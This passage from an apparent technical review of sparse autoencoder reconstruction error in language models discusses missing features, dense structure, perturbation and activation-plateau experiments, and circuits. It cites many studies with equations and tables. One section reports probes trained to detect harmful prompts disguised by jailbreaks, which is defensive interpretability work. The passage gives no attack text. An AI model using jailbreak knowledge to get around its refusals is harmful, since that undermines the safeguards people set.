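| Llama 3.1 8B | UN debates | 66.8% | 75.6% | 27% |

The largest gain was in Japanese, where the explained variance in Qwen doubled from 34.8% to 69.5%. After enough training, the added latents changed the explained variance on general text by less than 1%, because they were rarely active there. An added SAE trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower it by up to 31%.

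Most of the gain came from very few latents per token. When Koriagin and colleagues raised the number of active latents in the added SAE from 5 to 50, the explained variance on UN debates rose only from 77.4% to 79.8%. We would expect this if the error on this text came largely from a few missing features per token.

Training on the error was not essential. In a comparison, they added 1,024 latents to the original dictionary and trained only those latents on the new text. This worked equally well on UN debates and slightly better on chemistry and Russian, although it used three to nine more active latents per token. The similarity is not surprising, because

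$$\|x - (\hat{x} + \hat{e})\|^2 = \|e - \hat{e}\|^2,$$

so new latents that improve the reconstruction of the activation are also learning to reconstruct the error.

Many of the new latents had clear meanings, such as hydrogen chemistry or the stability of compounds. The latent in the original SAE most similar to the hydrogen latent responded to personal relationships. The chemistry latents averaged 0.75 on a test of how well descriptions predict which passages activate a latent, compared with 0.67 for a random sample of original latents. The researchers tested the chemistry latents on chemistry texts and the original ones on general web pages, so some of the difference could come from the texts.

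These experiments are good evidence that SAEs miss features, but the features are rare mainly in the SAE's training data. Qwen writes fluent Russian, so it must have been trained on many Russian texts. Some of the added latents may not be sparse on the new text. For example, a latent that marks text as Russian could be active on almost every Russian token.

Fine-tuning the entire SAE on one kind of text removed even more error, but still left 15 to 17% of the variance unexplained. With about 50 active latents, the fine-tuned SAEs explained 82.9% of the variance on Russian, 83.7% on chemistry and 85.0% on UN debates. On general text, the variance they explained fell from 72% to between 45% and 52%.

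Muhamed and colleagues, who had fine-tuned an SAE on physics, tried to favor rare concepts through the training loss as well. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which common concepts dominate. They replaced the average with a tilted loss,

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and a larger $t$ gives more weight to the worst examples. For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, the tilted loss at $t = 1$ is about 3.7, and it approaches 5 as $t$ grows. SAEs trained this way had latents that were easier to interpret and better at detecting concepts, with a similar effect on the language model's predictions. A large loss does not always indicate a rare concept, however. If a token's error comes from dense structure that the SAE cannot learn, the tilted loss directs training toward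 it all the same.

They also tested whether the features found by specialized SAEs affect a model's behavior. A classifier based on the small language model Pythia-70M was trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. To fix this, the researchers fine-tuned SAEs on 8 million tokens of related text, retrieved using five biographies as a guide. Switching off the latents that encoded gender increased accuracy for the worst-classified group by 12.5%. The result shows that specialized latents are useful, but it does not measure how much of the original SAE's error they account for.

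### Information missing from reconstructions

Another approach tests whether a classifier can still find a particular piece of information in an SAE's reconstruction of an activation. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried this with harmful requests. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one direction in the activations, at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The probes had to recognize prompts with harmful intent, including those disguised by jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They then tested the probes on new datasets with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

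They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Probes on the original activations scored above 0.999 even on the new datasets. The table shows how much lower the score was when they trained and tested the probes on reconstructions:

| SAE | Loss on training prompts | Loss on similar prompts | Loss on new datasets |
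|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On new datasets, the probe on Gemma Scope reconstructions ranked about 5% of pairs wrongly, compared with less than 0.1% for the probe on the activations. The activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error, so whatever made the difference must be in the error. Fine-tuning the SAE on chats reduced the loss by only about a fifth, so missing chat features probably explain only part of that loss.

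The reconstructions may still contain some of the information. Both kinds of probe were trained only on the original prompts, which they classified almost perfectly. The probe on reconstructions may have learned a pattern that worked on those prompts but not on the new datasets, even though a direction that worked on both was available. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new datasets would settle this, and training one on the error alone would show whether harmful intent is easy to detect there.

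Smith and colleagues list several possible causes, including directions missing from the dictionary and concepts that the SAE has learned poorly. Harmful intent also may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines could match SAEs on several probing tasks where SAEs had looked promising. Probes on a handful of latents provide less evidence about the error than probes on full reconstructions, because the information they miss may be in other latents.

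### Better sparse codes for the same dictionary

Some of the error could come from an encoder that selects the wrong latents or gives them the wrong strengths. To test this, Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which builds up a sparse code for each activation as follows:

1. Start with no active latents, so that the remainder $r$ is the whole activation.
2. Compute the dot product of $r$ with every dictionary direction, and activate the latent with the largest value.
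3. For each active latent, take its dot product with $r$ as the proposed change in its strength. This list of changes, $v$, is the one that reduces the squared error fastest.
4. Let $c = W_{dec}\,v$ be the resulting change in the reconstruction. Multiply $v$ by $\lambda = (r \cdot c)/(c \cdot c)$, the step size that reduces the error most, and add it to the strengths.
5. Set any negative strengths to zero, recompute $r$, and return to step 2 until enough latents are active.

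The earlier example by Cui and colleagues reconstructs the activation $(0.17, 0.3)$ from three dictionary directions 120 degrees apart. The ordinary encoder returned strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0, which left 25% of the squared length unexplained. Gradient pursuit also starts by giving the direction $(0, 1)$ a strength of 0.3, which leaves the remainder $(0.17, 0)$. It then gives the direction $(0.87, -0.5)$ a strength of 0.15, and the unexplained share falls to about 6%. Strengths of 0.4 and 0.2 would have made the error zero, but gradient pursuit doesn't reach them because it takes only one step after adding each latent instead of solving for the best strengths. Taking a single step makes it fast enough for large dictionaries.

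Gradient pursuit lowered the total FVU by only 3 to 5% and hardly changed FVU$_{nonlinear}$. Engels and colleagues suggest that gradient pursuit corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage. Uniform shrinkage cannot explain much of the gain, since O'Neill and colleagues found almost none in Gemma Scope, but individual latents could still have activated too weakly.

The flat FVU$_{nonlinear}$ is weaker evidence about the encoder than it seems. It measures how far the reconstruction is from a linear function of the activation, and gradient pursuit is highly nonlinear, so gradient pursuit could fix some of the encoder's mistakes while introducing as much nonlinearity of its own. The change in total FVU is easier to interpret. It shows that a better choice of code removes little of the error for this dictionary and this number of latents.

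This seems to conflict with the proof that SAE encoders cannot infer sparse codes accurately. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, better inference methods recovered the correct codes much more often for little extra computation. But the wrong latents can reconstruct an activation almost as well as the right ones. In that case, choosing better latents improves the interpretation more than it reduces the error.

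*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes an experiment on synthetic data with 5,000 features, 10 of them active at a time. The experiment kept the latents that an SAE had selected and recalculated their strengths by least squares, which minimizes the reconstruction error. For most types of SAE, the new strengths matched the true features less well than the original ones, because the SAE had selected the wrong latents. Only TopK SAEs made useful selections.

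### Error inherited from earlier layers

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so part of an SAE's error could be structure from earlier in the model that researchers can already describe with other SAEs. Engels and colleagues used linear regressions to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each from the output of an SAE for the previous layer's activation, the attention block or the MLP. All the SAEs had 16,384 latents, with about 60 active. Each SAE's output predicted 6–10% of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear error.

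The layer-20 activation predicts about half of the total error. An SAE for the previous layer predicts little of it, even though most of the layer-20 activation comes from that layer, probably because the two SAEs leave out the same directions. If a direction is missing from both dictionaries, the earlier SAE's output contains no information about it, even when the model carries it from one layer to the next. Predicting the layer-20 error from the earlier SAE's error, instead of from its output, would test this.

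The output of the layer-20 SAE predicted 50% of that SAE's own nonlinear error, but much of this follows from the definition. Let $N$ stand for the nonlinear error. As shown earlier, $N = L[\hat{x}] - \hat{x}$, where $L[\hat{x}]$ is the best linear prediction of the reconstruction from the activation, so

$$\hat{x} = L[\hat{x}] - N.$$

The two terms on the right are uncorrelated, so $N$ makes up a fixed share of the reconstruction's variance. Using the earlier rough figures for this SAE, the variance of $N$ is 0.155 of the activation's variance, and the reconstruction's is about 0.69. A regression from $\hat{x}$ must therefore explain at least $0.155/0.69$, or 22%, of the variance in $N$, whatever the error contains. The minimum is higher if $N$ is concentrated in certain directions.

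The same problem could affect the predictions from earlier layers. SAEs at neighboring layers learn many similar latents, which switch on and off at similar times. The earlier SAE's output would then be correlated with the nonlinear part of the later SAE's output, even if the model had passed on no nonlinear structure. For circuit analysis, the 6 to 10% of total error is the more useful result, because researchers can connect that small part of the error to latents they may already understand.

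Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, removed inherited structure before training. They selected several layers of a model and fitted a linear map $A$ with an offset $c$ to predict each selected layer's activation from the one before. The SAE for the later layer learned only the remainder. Writing $h$ for the activations, $\rho$ for the remainder and hats for reconstructions, the later activation and its reconstruction are

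$$h_{later} = A h_{earlier} + c + \rho, \qquad \hat{h}_{later} = A\hat{h}_{earlier} + c + \hat{\rho}.$$

Subtracting them gives the later error:

$$e_{later} = A\,e_{earlier} + (\rho - \hat{\rho}).$$

The later error is thus the earlier error carried forward plus whatever the new SAE misses. This makes the inherited part explicit, but mistakes accumulate. At four layers of Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 78 to 86% of the variance, while ordinary SAEs of the same width and sparsity explained 82 to 90%.

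Their dictionaries contained fewer nearly duplicate directions, however, and the model predicted text better when the researchers replaced all the selected layers with reconstructions. In Gemma 2 9B, the model's loss rose about half as much as with ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better in this test when few latents were active. They were also usually better in Pythia when researchers switched off latents to try to remove a misleading association.

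The results suggest that ordinary SAEs use many of their latents to represent the same inherited structure at each layer. This is not evidence that the structure makes up much of the error, because reconstructions became less accurate when the dictionary no longer had to represent it.

### Channels for dense and predictable structure

Delisle and Tan used the simplest dense channel, a separate coefficient for the first principal component (PC1). It lowered content error by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Their method used 64 latents plus the PC1 coefficient, one more number than an ordinary SAE uses. With 63 latents, and so no extra number, it kept 99.4% of the gain in Qwen and 68 to 80% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Most of the improvement therefore came from the separate channel rather than the extra number.

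The correction lowered Qwen's content FVU from 33% to about 22%, close to that of Gemma 2 and Pythia-1.4B. PC1 therefore explains why Qwen's SAEs were unusually bad, but not the roughly 20% error they share with other models' SAEs.

Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has about the same variance. In a separate comparison on Qwen with the same number of coefficients, it lowered content error by 39.4%, compared with 37.6% for removing PC1. But total error rose to 2.4 times that of an ordinary SAE, because whitening reduces the weight of PC1 errors in training, and small relative errors in PC1 are large in absolute terms.

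Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, looked for dense structure that comes from context. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations, which is roughly how many numbers are needed to locate an activation among all those at the same position in the text. The intrinsic dimension rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant in artificial data without this dependence on position. They conclude that later activations contain more concepts.

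This fits Gao and colleagues' suggestion that later tokens are harder to reconstruct because they contain more features. The structure would be dense only in the sense that many features are active at once, so each feature could still have its own direction.

Much of this information also seems to be predictable. Lubana and colleagues found that combinations of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could reproduce up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. However, some of this would be expected from any 500 vectors. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B, 500 random directions would reproduce about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly across dimensions. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so activations from unrelated texts could reproduce far more.

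They then built an SAE with a channel for context. An attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier tokens, estimates the predictable part of the activation, and sparse latents reconstruct the rest. They trained it on 1 billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B and compared it with standard SAEs:

| Text | Variance explained by a BatchTopK SAE | With the context channel |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 72% | 73% |
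| Web pages | 79% | 79% |
| Computer code | 75% | 75% |

The channel accounted for about three-quarters or more of the length of the reconstructions, yet the total error stayed almost the same. The benefit was in interpretation, since the predictable part followed the events of a story, while the sparse part and ordinary SAEs mostly followed individual words. If slowly changing structure had made up much of the error, giving it a channel should have reduced the error more. Ordinary SAEs must therefore already reconstruct most of this structure, although they scatter it over many latents.

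*Shaped SAEs* (2026) divides each activation into a "live" part, which the SAE reconstructs, and a "quiet" part, which the SAE does not receive. With only the reconstructed live part, Gemma 2 2B kept 89 to 94% of its predictive performance. It kept 92 to 95% with the exact live part, so most of the loss came from leaving out the quiet part. Restoring the quiet part raised the figure to 99%. The model clearly uses information in the quiet part, but the experiment does not explain that information, which bypasses the SAE's dictionary.

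### Rare features and dense structure compared

The experiments differ in their models and measures, but the share of error that each method removes gives a rough idea of what matters:

| Change to the SAE | Share of error removed | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole SAE on one kind of text | 51–69% | Same kind of text |
| Add 1,024 latents for one kind of text | 16–53% | Same kind of text |
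| Remove PC1 before training | 34% in Qwen, 1–5% in others (outside PC1) | Wikipedia |
| Use gradient pursuit | 3–5% | General |
| Add a context channel | 0–4% | Stories, web pages and code |

Missing features are the best explanation for much of the error on text unlike the SAE's training data. Adding a few latents removes a large share of that error, and many of the new latents are easy to describe. These percentages don't apply to general text, where latents for chemistry or Russian barely change the error. A general SAE would need latents for a very large number of such subjects before its total error fell noticeably.

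The argument for dense structure is that it exists and that models use it. The small gains from dense channels show only that SAEs already reconstruct most of the structure that such channels can capture. A channel for one direction, or for what the context predicts, cannot capture dense information that is new at each token and spread over hundreds of directions.

The limit on active latents makes it harder to choose between the two. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error stays about the same size in wider dictionaries but shrinks when more latents may be active. One possible reason is that an SAE leaves out features it has latents for because too many are active at once. Those features would look much like dense structure in the error.

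This could also explain part of the 15 to 17% that remained after Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned whole SAEs, since those SAEs still used only about 50 latents per token. If fine-tuning with several hundred active latents removed most of that remainder, it would probably not be dense noise. The number of active latents would have to stay well below the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen's activations, because with enough of them an SAE can reconstruct anything, including noise.

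## Perturbation experiments on the model's output

Removing a large SAE error would leave the model's predictions unchanged if the error were noise in directions that don't affect later layers, while a much smaller error could change the next word. To measure the effect, researchers replace the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction and compare the model's predictions with the original ones.

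### Reconstructions compared with random noise

The usual measure is the KL divergence. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $P_i$ with the real activation and $Q_i$ with the reconstruction, then

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. The model's loss is less sensitive because it depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes them to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. If the first token is the one that comes next, the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.07.

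A KL value is hard to interpret by itself, since almost any change to an activation alters the predictions somewhat. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee therefore compared each reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the activation $x$. If the SAE error has length $\epsilon$, the random vector is $x + \epsilon u$, where $u$ is a random unit vector. Gurnee used residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small, with a width 32 times the activation's dimension, and replaced the activations of one layer at a time, at every token, on about 2 million tokens of text.

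Depending on the layer, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by average KL divergence, and raised the loss two to four times as much. Gurnee called the errors "pathological" and suggested that reducing the reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model.

Several other substitutions tested whether the cause was simply that the reconstructions were too short:

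| Replacement for the activation $x$ | Change in the predictions |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ | Large |
| $\hat{x}$, stretched to the length of $x$ | Slightly larger |
| Random vector at the same distance from $x$ as $\hat{x}$ | Much smaller |
| Random vector at the same angle to $x$ as $\hat{x}$ | Much smaller |
| $x$, shortened to the length of $\hat{x}$ | Almost none |

Shortening the activation had almost no effect, and restoring the reconstruction's length did not help. The damage therefore came from the direction of the error, not from shrinkage.

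Another possible cause was that SAE errors at different tokens resemble each other and add up, while independent random errors partly cancel. To check this, Gurnee replaced only the 32nd token's activation in each of 16,000 texts. The KL divergence fell for every kind of substitution, but at that token it was still more than twice as large for the SAE reconstruction as for the random vector. The same was true at the next token for every layer except the last.

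The damage varied widely between tokens. For single tokens at layer 6, Gurnee drew 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original activation as the reconstruction and compared their effects with the reconstruction's. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and many did far more. Tokens with a large gap between reconstruction and random damage at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too. These tokens followed no obvious pattern, and the gap did not depend on how common the token was.

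For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, and more of the difference came from the change in length. Gurnee expected a smaller effect because an attention output is a single layer's contribution, while the residual stream contains the contributions of all earlier layers.

### Random directions and real variation

Gurnee's first possible explanation concerned the baseline. A random direction is spread evenly over all dimensions of the activation space, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If a model has 1,000-dimensional activations and ignores 500 of the dimensions, then on average half the squared length of a random vector falls in the ignored dimensions and has no effect.

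For small errors, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's length, so this random vector would increase it half as much as an error that lies entirely in the dimensions the model uses. By the same reasoning, GPT-2 small would produce Gurnee's ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 if the SAE errors lay within about 170 to 350 of its 768 dimensions and the rest did not affect the output. The ratios alone are therefore no evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful.

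Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used a more realistic baseline. They drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so the artificial ones vary most in the same directions as real ones. They then perturbed real activations by moving each one toward an artificial one. GPT-2 small was much more sensitive to these perturbations than to evenly spread noise, and even more sensitive when they moved a real activation toward another real one.

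Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this design. Moving an activation $x$ a fraction $s$ of the way toward a target $t$ gives

$$x + s\,(t - x) = (1 - s)\,x + s\,t.$$

With $s = 0.3$, the perturbation adds part of the target but also weakens everything in the original activation by 30%. Models are especially sensitive to this weakening. Lee and Heimersheim point to an earlier Anthropic experiment in which switching off an active SAE latent had a much larger effect than doubling it. An SAE error does not necessarily subtract the original activation, so the comparison was unfair.

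Their improved baseline perturbs $x$ in the direction $x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two activations unrelated to $x$. If activations are sums of features, this direction is a mixture of features, some with positive and some with negative strengths. Pairs of artificial activations had almost the same effect as pairs of real ones. Most of the extra sensitivity toward real activations had apparently come from subtracting $x$. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in that result.

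Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment. The reconstructions again did much more damage than evenly spread noise at the same distance. But the new baselines did about as much damage on average as the reconstructions, and at layer 6 the two matched closely for SAEs with different L0 values. They conclude that SAE errors are no longer pathologically harmful.

Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which somewhat overstates the evidence. The match varied considerably from layer to layer, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. They also compared averages, which don't explain why many individual reconstructions did far more damage than typical noise. Gurnee's measurement holds up, but it now has a more ordinary explanation. SAE errors lie mostly in directions along which activations vary, and the model is sensitive to those directions. We would expect the same result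 whether the errors consist of missing features, features with the wrong strengths, or dense information.

The new baseline is not a perfect match for SAE errors either. SAEs best reconstruct the directions in which activations vary most, so their errors are spread more evenly across directions than the activations are. A closer control would take the SAE error from an unrelated token, scale it to the length of the token's own error and add it to the activation. If the token's own error damaged the model's output more than the unrelated error did, the SAE would be losing something specific to that token.

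### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that rotating a real activation in a random direction hardly changed the model's predictions until the angle reached about 40 degrees, whereas rotating an artificial activation changed them immediately. They call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau. This finding does not depend on the disputed directions.

They suggest that plateaus come from error correction. Later layers may have learned to ignore the weak interference that superposition causes. About 100 of perhaps 20,000 features are active in a real activation. A random perturbation changes thousands of features slightly, and most of these changes may be too weak to have an effect.

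In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) examined which parts of GPT-2 Large produce the effect. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and moved gradually from one text's activation to the other's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first text, changed abruptly partway, and then stayed close to that of the second. These plateaus became flatter, and the boundary between them sharper, with each successive layer. The plateaus vanished when they held the MLP outputs fixed, while fixing the attention outputs had little effect. The regions of stable output are also much larger than the polytopes within which an MLP behaves linearly, as Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) note in *Characterizing stable regions*.

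Plateaus make it harder to infer damage from the length of an error. An error that stays on the plateau barely changes the output, but a slightly longer one that crosses a boundary can change it completely. This may be why some of Gurnee's reconstructions were harmless and others at similar distances were very damaging, although nobody has checked whether the damaging ones had crossed a boundary.

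When Lee and Heimersheim extended SAE errors beyond their normal length, the KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose steadily. At equal length, errors from sparser SAEs raised it more. End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's predictions as well as, or instead of, the activation itself. Their errors are often large, but the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. The average distance between two real activations at that layer was about 82, so in some directions an error can be more than half that long and still have little effect on the model's output.

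Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, asked whether activations built entirely from SAE latents behave like real ones. They replaced each active latent of a real activation with another latent that was active about equally often, keeping the strengths the same. In a more careful version, they also preserved the angles between the strongest latent and the others. They then moved real activations toward these targets and recorded the distance at which the final layer's output changed fastest:

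| Target | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Latents matched for frequency and angles | 21.7 |
| Latents matched for frequency only | 24.8 |
| Artificial activation with matching mean and covariance | 26.2 |

The model reacted to the carefully matched combinations almost as early as to real activations. All four directions subtract the original activation, so this shared flaw cannot explain the differences between them. Distance to the target explains part of the gap between the two kinds of latent combination, because the gap shrank when the researchers measured each step relative to that distance.

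The synthetic activations worked less well as starting points, since perturbing them changed the output sooner than perturbing real activations did, even with the angles preserved. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the absence of SAE error in sums of latents contributed very little to this difference. The plateaus around real activations apparently come from the way their features are combined, which the matching procedure only partly captured.

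More recent experiments on larger models confirm that some directions have a special status. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, perturbed activations along two directions at once in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances at which each direction on its own breaks the plateau. They found that a combination with components $a_1$ and $a_2$ breaks it approximately when

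$$\left(\frac{a_1}{r_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{a_2}{r_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

If $p$ is 2, a perturbation split between the two directions has the same effect as one of the same length along either direction, once we allow for their different sensitivities. If $p$ is greater than 2, the mixture has to be longer to have the same effect, so the model responds more strongly to the separate directions than to mixtures of them. In Gemma 2 9B, $p$ averaged 2.42 for differences between contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.28 for the directions of frequently active SAE latents. It was between 2.03 and 2.05 for random directions, principal components and averaged differences between unrelated activations. The contrasting prompts gave similar results in all six models.

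For SAE errors, this means that a single missing feature should do more damage than an equally long error spread over many features, but the difference is modest. With $p = 2.28$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$, or 1.04, times as long as a perturbation along one of them to break the plateau. If the formula also holds for 100 directions, the factor is about 1.33. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think that $p$ would be higher for the model's true features, because in a toy model with known features, $p$ fell toward 2 as they rotated the directions away from those features. They also found directions with a high $p$ that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high $p$ is not enough to identify a feature.

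In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) show that matching the mean and covariance of real activations is not enough to make a model process artificial ones the same way. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Real activations generally grow slightly longer as they pass through a block of layers, while artificial ones with the same mean and covariance often shrink. At the best layer of each model, this difference alone separated real from artificial activations with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. The artificial activations behaved increasingly like real ones as they passed through more layers, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

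This shows that activations have structure beyond their covariance. An SAE error could disturb that structure more than a random error of the same size would. It does not overturn Lee and Heimersheim's conclusion, because their perturbations start from a real activation and use artificial ones only to choose a direction, and directions from pairs of real activations gave almost the same result.

### Restoring one part of the error

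The experiments so far treat the error as a whole. Engels and colleagues tested its linear and nonlinear parts separately, adding one of them back to the reconstruction before running the rest of the model. They tested all the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B that had about 60 active latents or a width of 16,384.

They measured how much of the lost performance each part restored. For example, if the loss is 2.0 with the real activation, 2.4 with the reconstruction, and 2.2 after adding back the nonlinear error, that part recovers 50% of the increase. They compared the result with two simple predictions, one based on the part's average length and the other on the share of the missing variance it restores. Both predictions were reasonably accurate for both parts, though the linear error may have recovered slightly more than expected from its size.

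The nonlinear error therefore harms the model's output. If it lay in directions that don't affect the output, or if later layers corrected it completely, adding it back would have recovered almost nothing. For the SAE with 16,384 latents and about 60 active, whose linear and nonlinear errors are about equal, dismissing the nonlinear error as noise would leave roughly half of the damage unexplained.

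A short calculation shows why recovery might follow size. Write $\hat{e}$ for the linear error and $N$ for the nonlinear error. If the damage is a quadratic function of the error, with a matrix $F$ that describes the model's sensitivity to each direction, then the average damage is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{e} + N)^\top F\,(\hat{e} + N)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{e}^\top F\,\hat{e}\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[N^\top F\,N\big].$$

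If $F$ is the same for all tokens, the cross term disappears because $N$ is uncorrelated with every linear function of the activation. The total damage is then the sum of the damage from each part. If the model is about equally sensitive to the directions of both parts, each part's share of the damage matches its share of the variance. We would therefore expect proportional recovery if the two parts differed only in size. The plateaus show that damage is not really quadratic, so this is only an approximation.

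Adding the nonlinear error $N = L[\hat{x}] - \hat{x}$ back to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ gives $L[\hat{x}]$, the best linear prediction of $\hat{x}$ from the activation. The model then receives a linear function of its own activation, with some directions weakened. The improvement shows that this linear function preserves the model's predictions better than the SAE's output does. Removing the SAE's mistakes can be enough to produce that improvement, so the result does not show that the nonlinear error contains features.

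Suppose an SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly, except that one latent sometimes turns on when it should be off. If these mistakes are unrelated to any direction in the activation, the whole error is nonlinear. The false signal may disrupt later layers and raise the loss. Adding the error back cancels that signal and recovers all of the lost performance, even though the SAE had not missed any feature in the activation.

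The test also had no random baseline. Lee and Heimersheim's results suggest that subtracting almost any vector of the same length would do similar damage if it lay along directions in which activations vary. Missing features, dense information and mistakes by the SAE could all have produced the recovery that Engels and colleagues measured.

### Error size and damage in other models

Within one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the size of an error part was a good guide to its effect. Comparisons across layers give a more complicated picture. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced activations at eight layers of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, with reconstructions from SAEs of 131,072 latents. The loss in this table is in bits, smoothed by spreading half of the probability evenly over the vocabulary:

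| Layer | KL divergence (bits) | Same top prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.1 | 0.8% | 15.7 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 14.7% | 12.1 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 36.2% | 8.7 |
| 30 | 1.1 | 67.0% | 6.2 |
| No replacement | 0 | 100% | 5.3 |

Guessing evenly among all tokens would give a loss of 17.0, so replacing layer 4 destroyed almost all of the model's ability to predict text. To find out why early layers did so badly, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the predictions implied by the original and reconstructed activations, both immediately after the replacement and a few layers later. At layers 4 and 8, the predictions already differed noticeably after the replacement, and the next one or two layers made the difference much larger. In the middle layers, the difference started small but accumulated. At layers 24 and above, it started small and hardly grew.

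The growth of early errors is consistent with error correction, because plateaus protect only against small errors. Once an error has pushed the activation across a plateau's boundary, the same layers that flatten the plateaus move the activation further from where it should be.

These figures probably overstate the damage that SAEs normally do. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest latents for each token, whether or not the SAE was trained with that limit, and did not compare the reconstructions with random vectors. In GPT-2 small, where layer depth mattered much less, replacement raised the loss by only about 0.2 bits.

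Even at a single layer, two SAEs with equally large errors can affect the model differently. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that the mean squared error and the number of active latents do not determine which information the reconstructions preserve. For example, one SAE might reconstruct the activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ as $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, while another reconstructs them as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. Both use one latent per activation and have the same total error, but only the first SAE's error would affect a later layer that reads only the first coordinate.

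A larger reconstruction error can even go with a smaller effect on the model's output. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), a design called RouteSAE had a reconstruction error about 30% larger than a TopK SAE's with the same number of active latents, but its KL divergence was about a quarter lower. The SAEs that Poduval and colleagues trained without inherited structure also had larger errors but smaller effects. In Pythia-1.4B, they preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level when the researchers computed each reconstruction from the original model's activation. With 320 active latents, they raised the loss only from 2.26 to 2.40.

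The size of the error is also a poor guide to whether researchers can predict the combined effect of changing several latents. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one point in Gemma 3 1B on three tasks, including subject–verb agreement. The correlation between a prompt's FVU and mistakes in predicting the sign of the combined effect was between −0.11 and −0.01.

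Removing the error sometimes improves the model's performance. *Prisma* (2025) reports that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions lowered the loss at some layers of CLIP and DINO, two vision models. In one set of CLIP SAEs, the effect was strongest in the later layers. One possible reason for the improvement is that the SAE filters out noise. The SAE introduced in *ScopeSAE* also lowered a language model's loss. It removes the part of the activation that does not contribute to predicting the next token, which shifts probability toward the correct token.

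The same SAE's predictions were more often right but further from the original model's, with a KL divergence more than four times that of the TopK SAE. The part it removed made the model worse at predicting text but still influenced its output. Researchers would have to account for that part too to explain the model's actual behavior, including its mistakes.

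## Circuits built from sparse autoencoders with error nodes

Perturbation experiments show that SAE errors affect a model's predictions, but they don't show which steps of a computation depend on those errors. Circuit analysis can locate those steps. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) traces how models carry out individual tasks, using SAE latents as the parts of each circuit and adding a node for each SAE's error.

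### Nodes, indirect effects and faithfulness

They write each activation as

$$x = \sum_i z_i v_i + b_{dec} + e,$$

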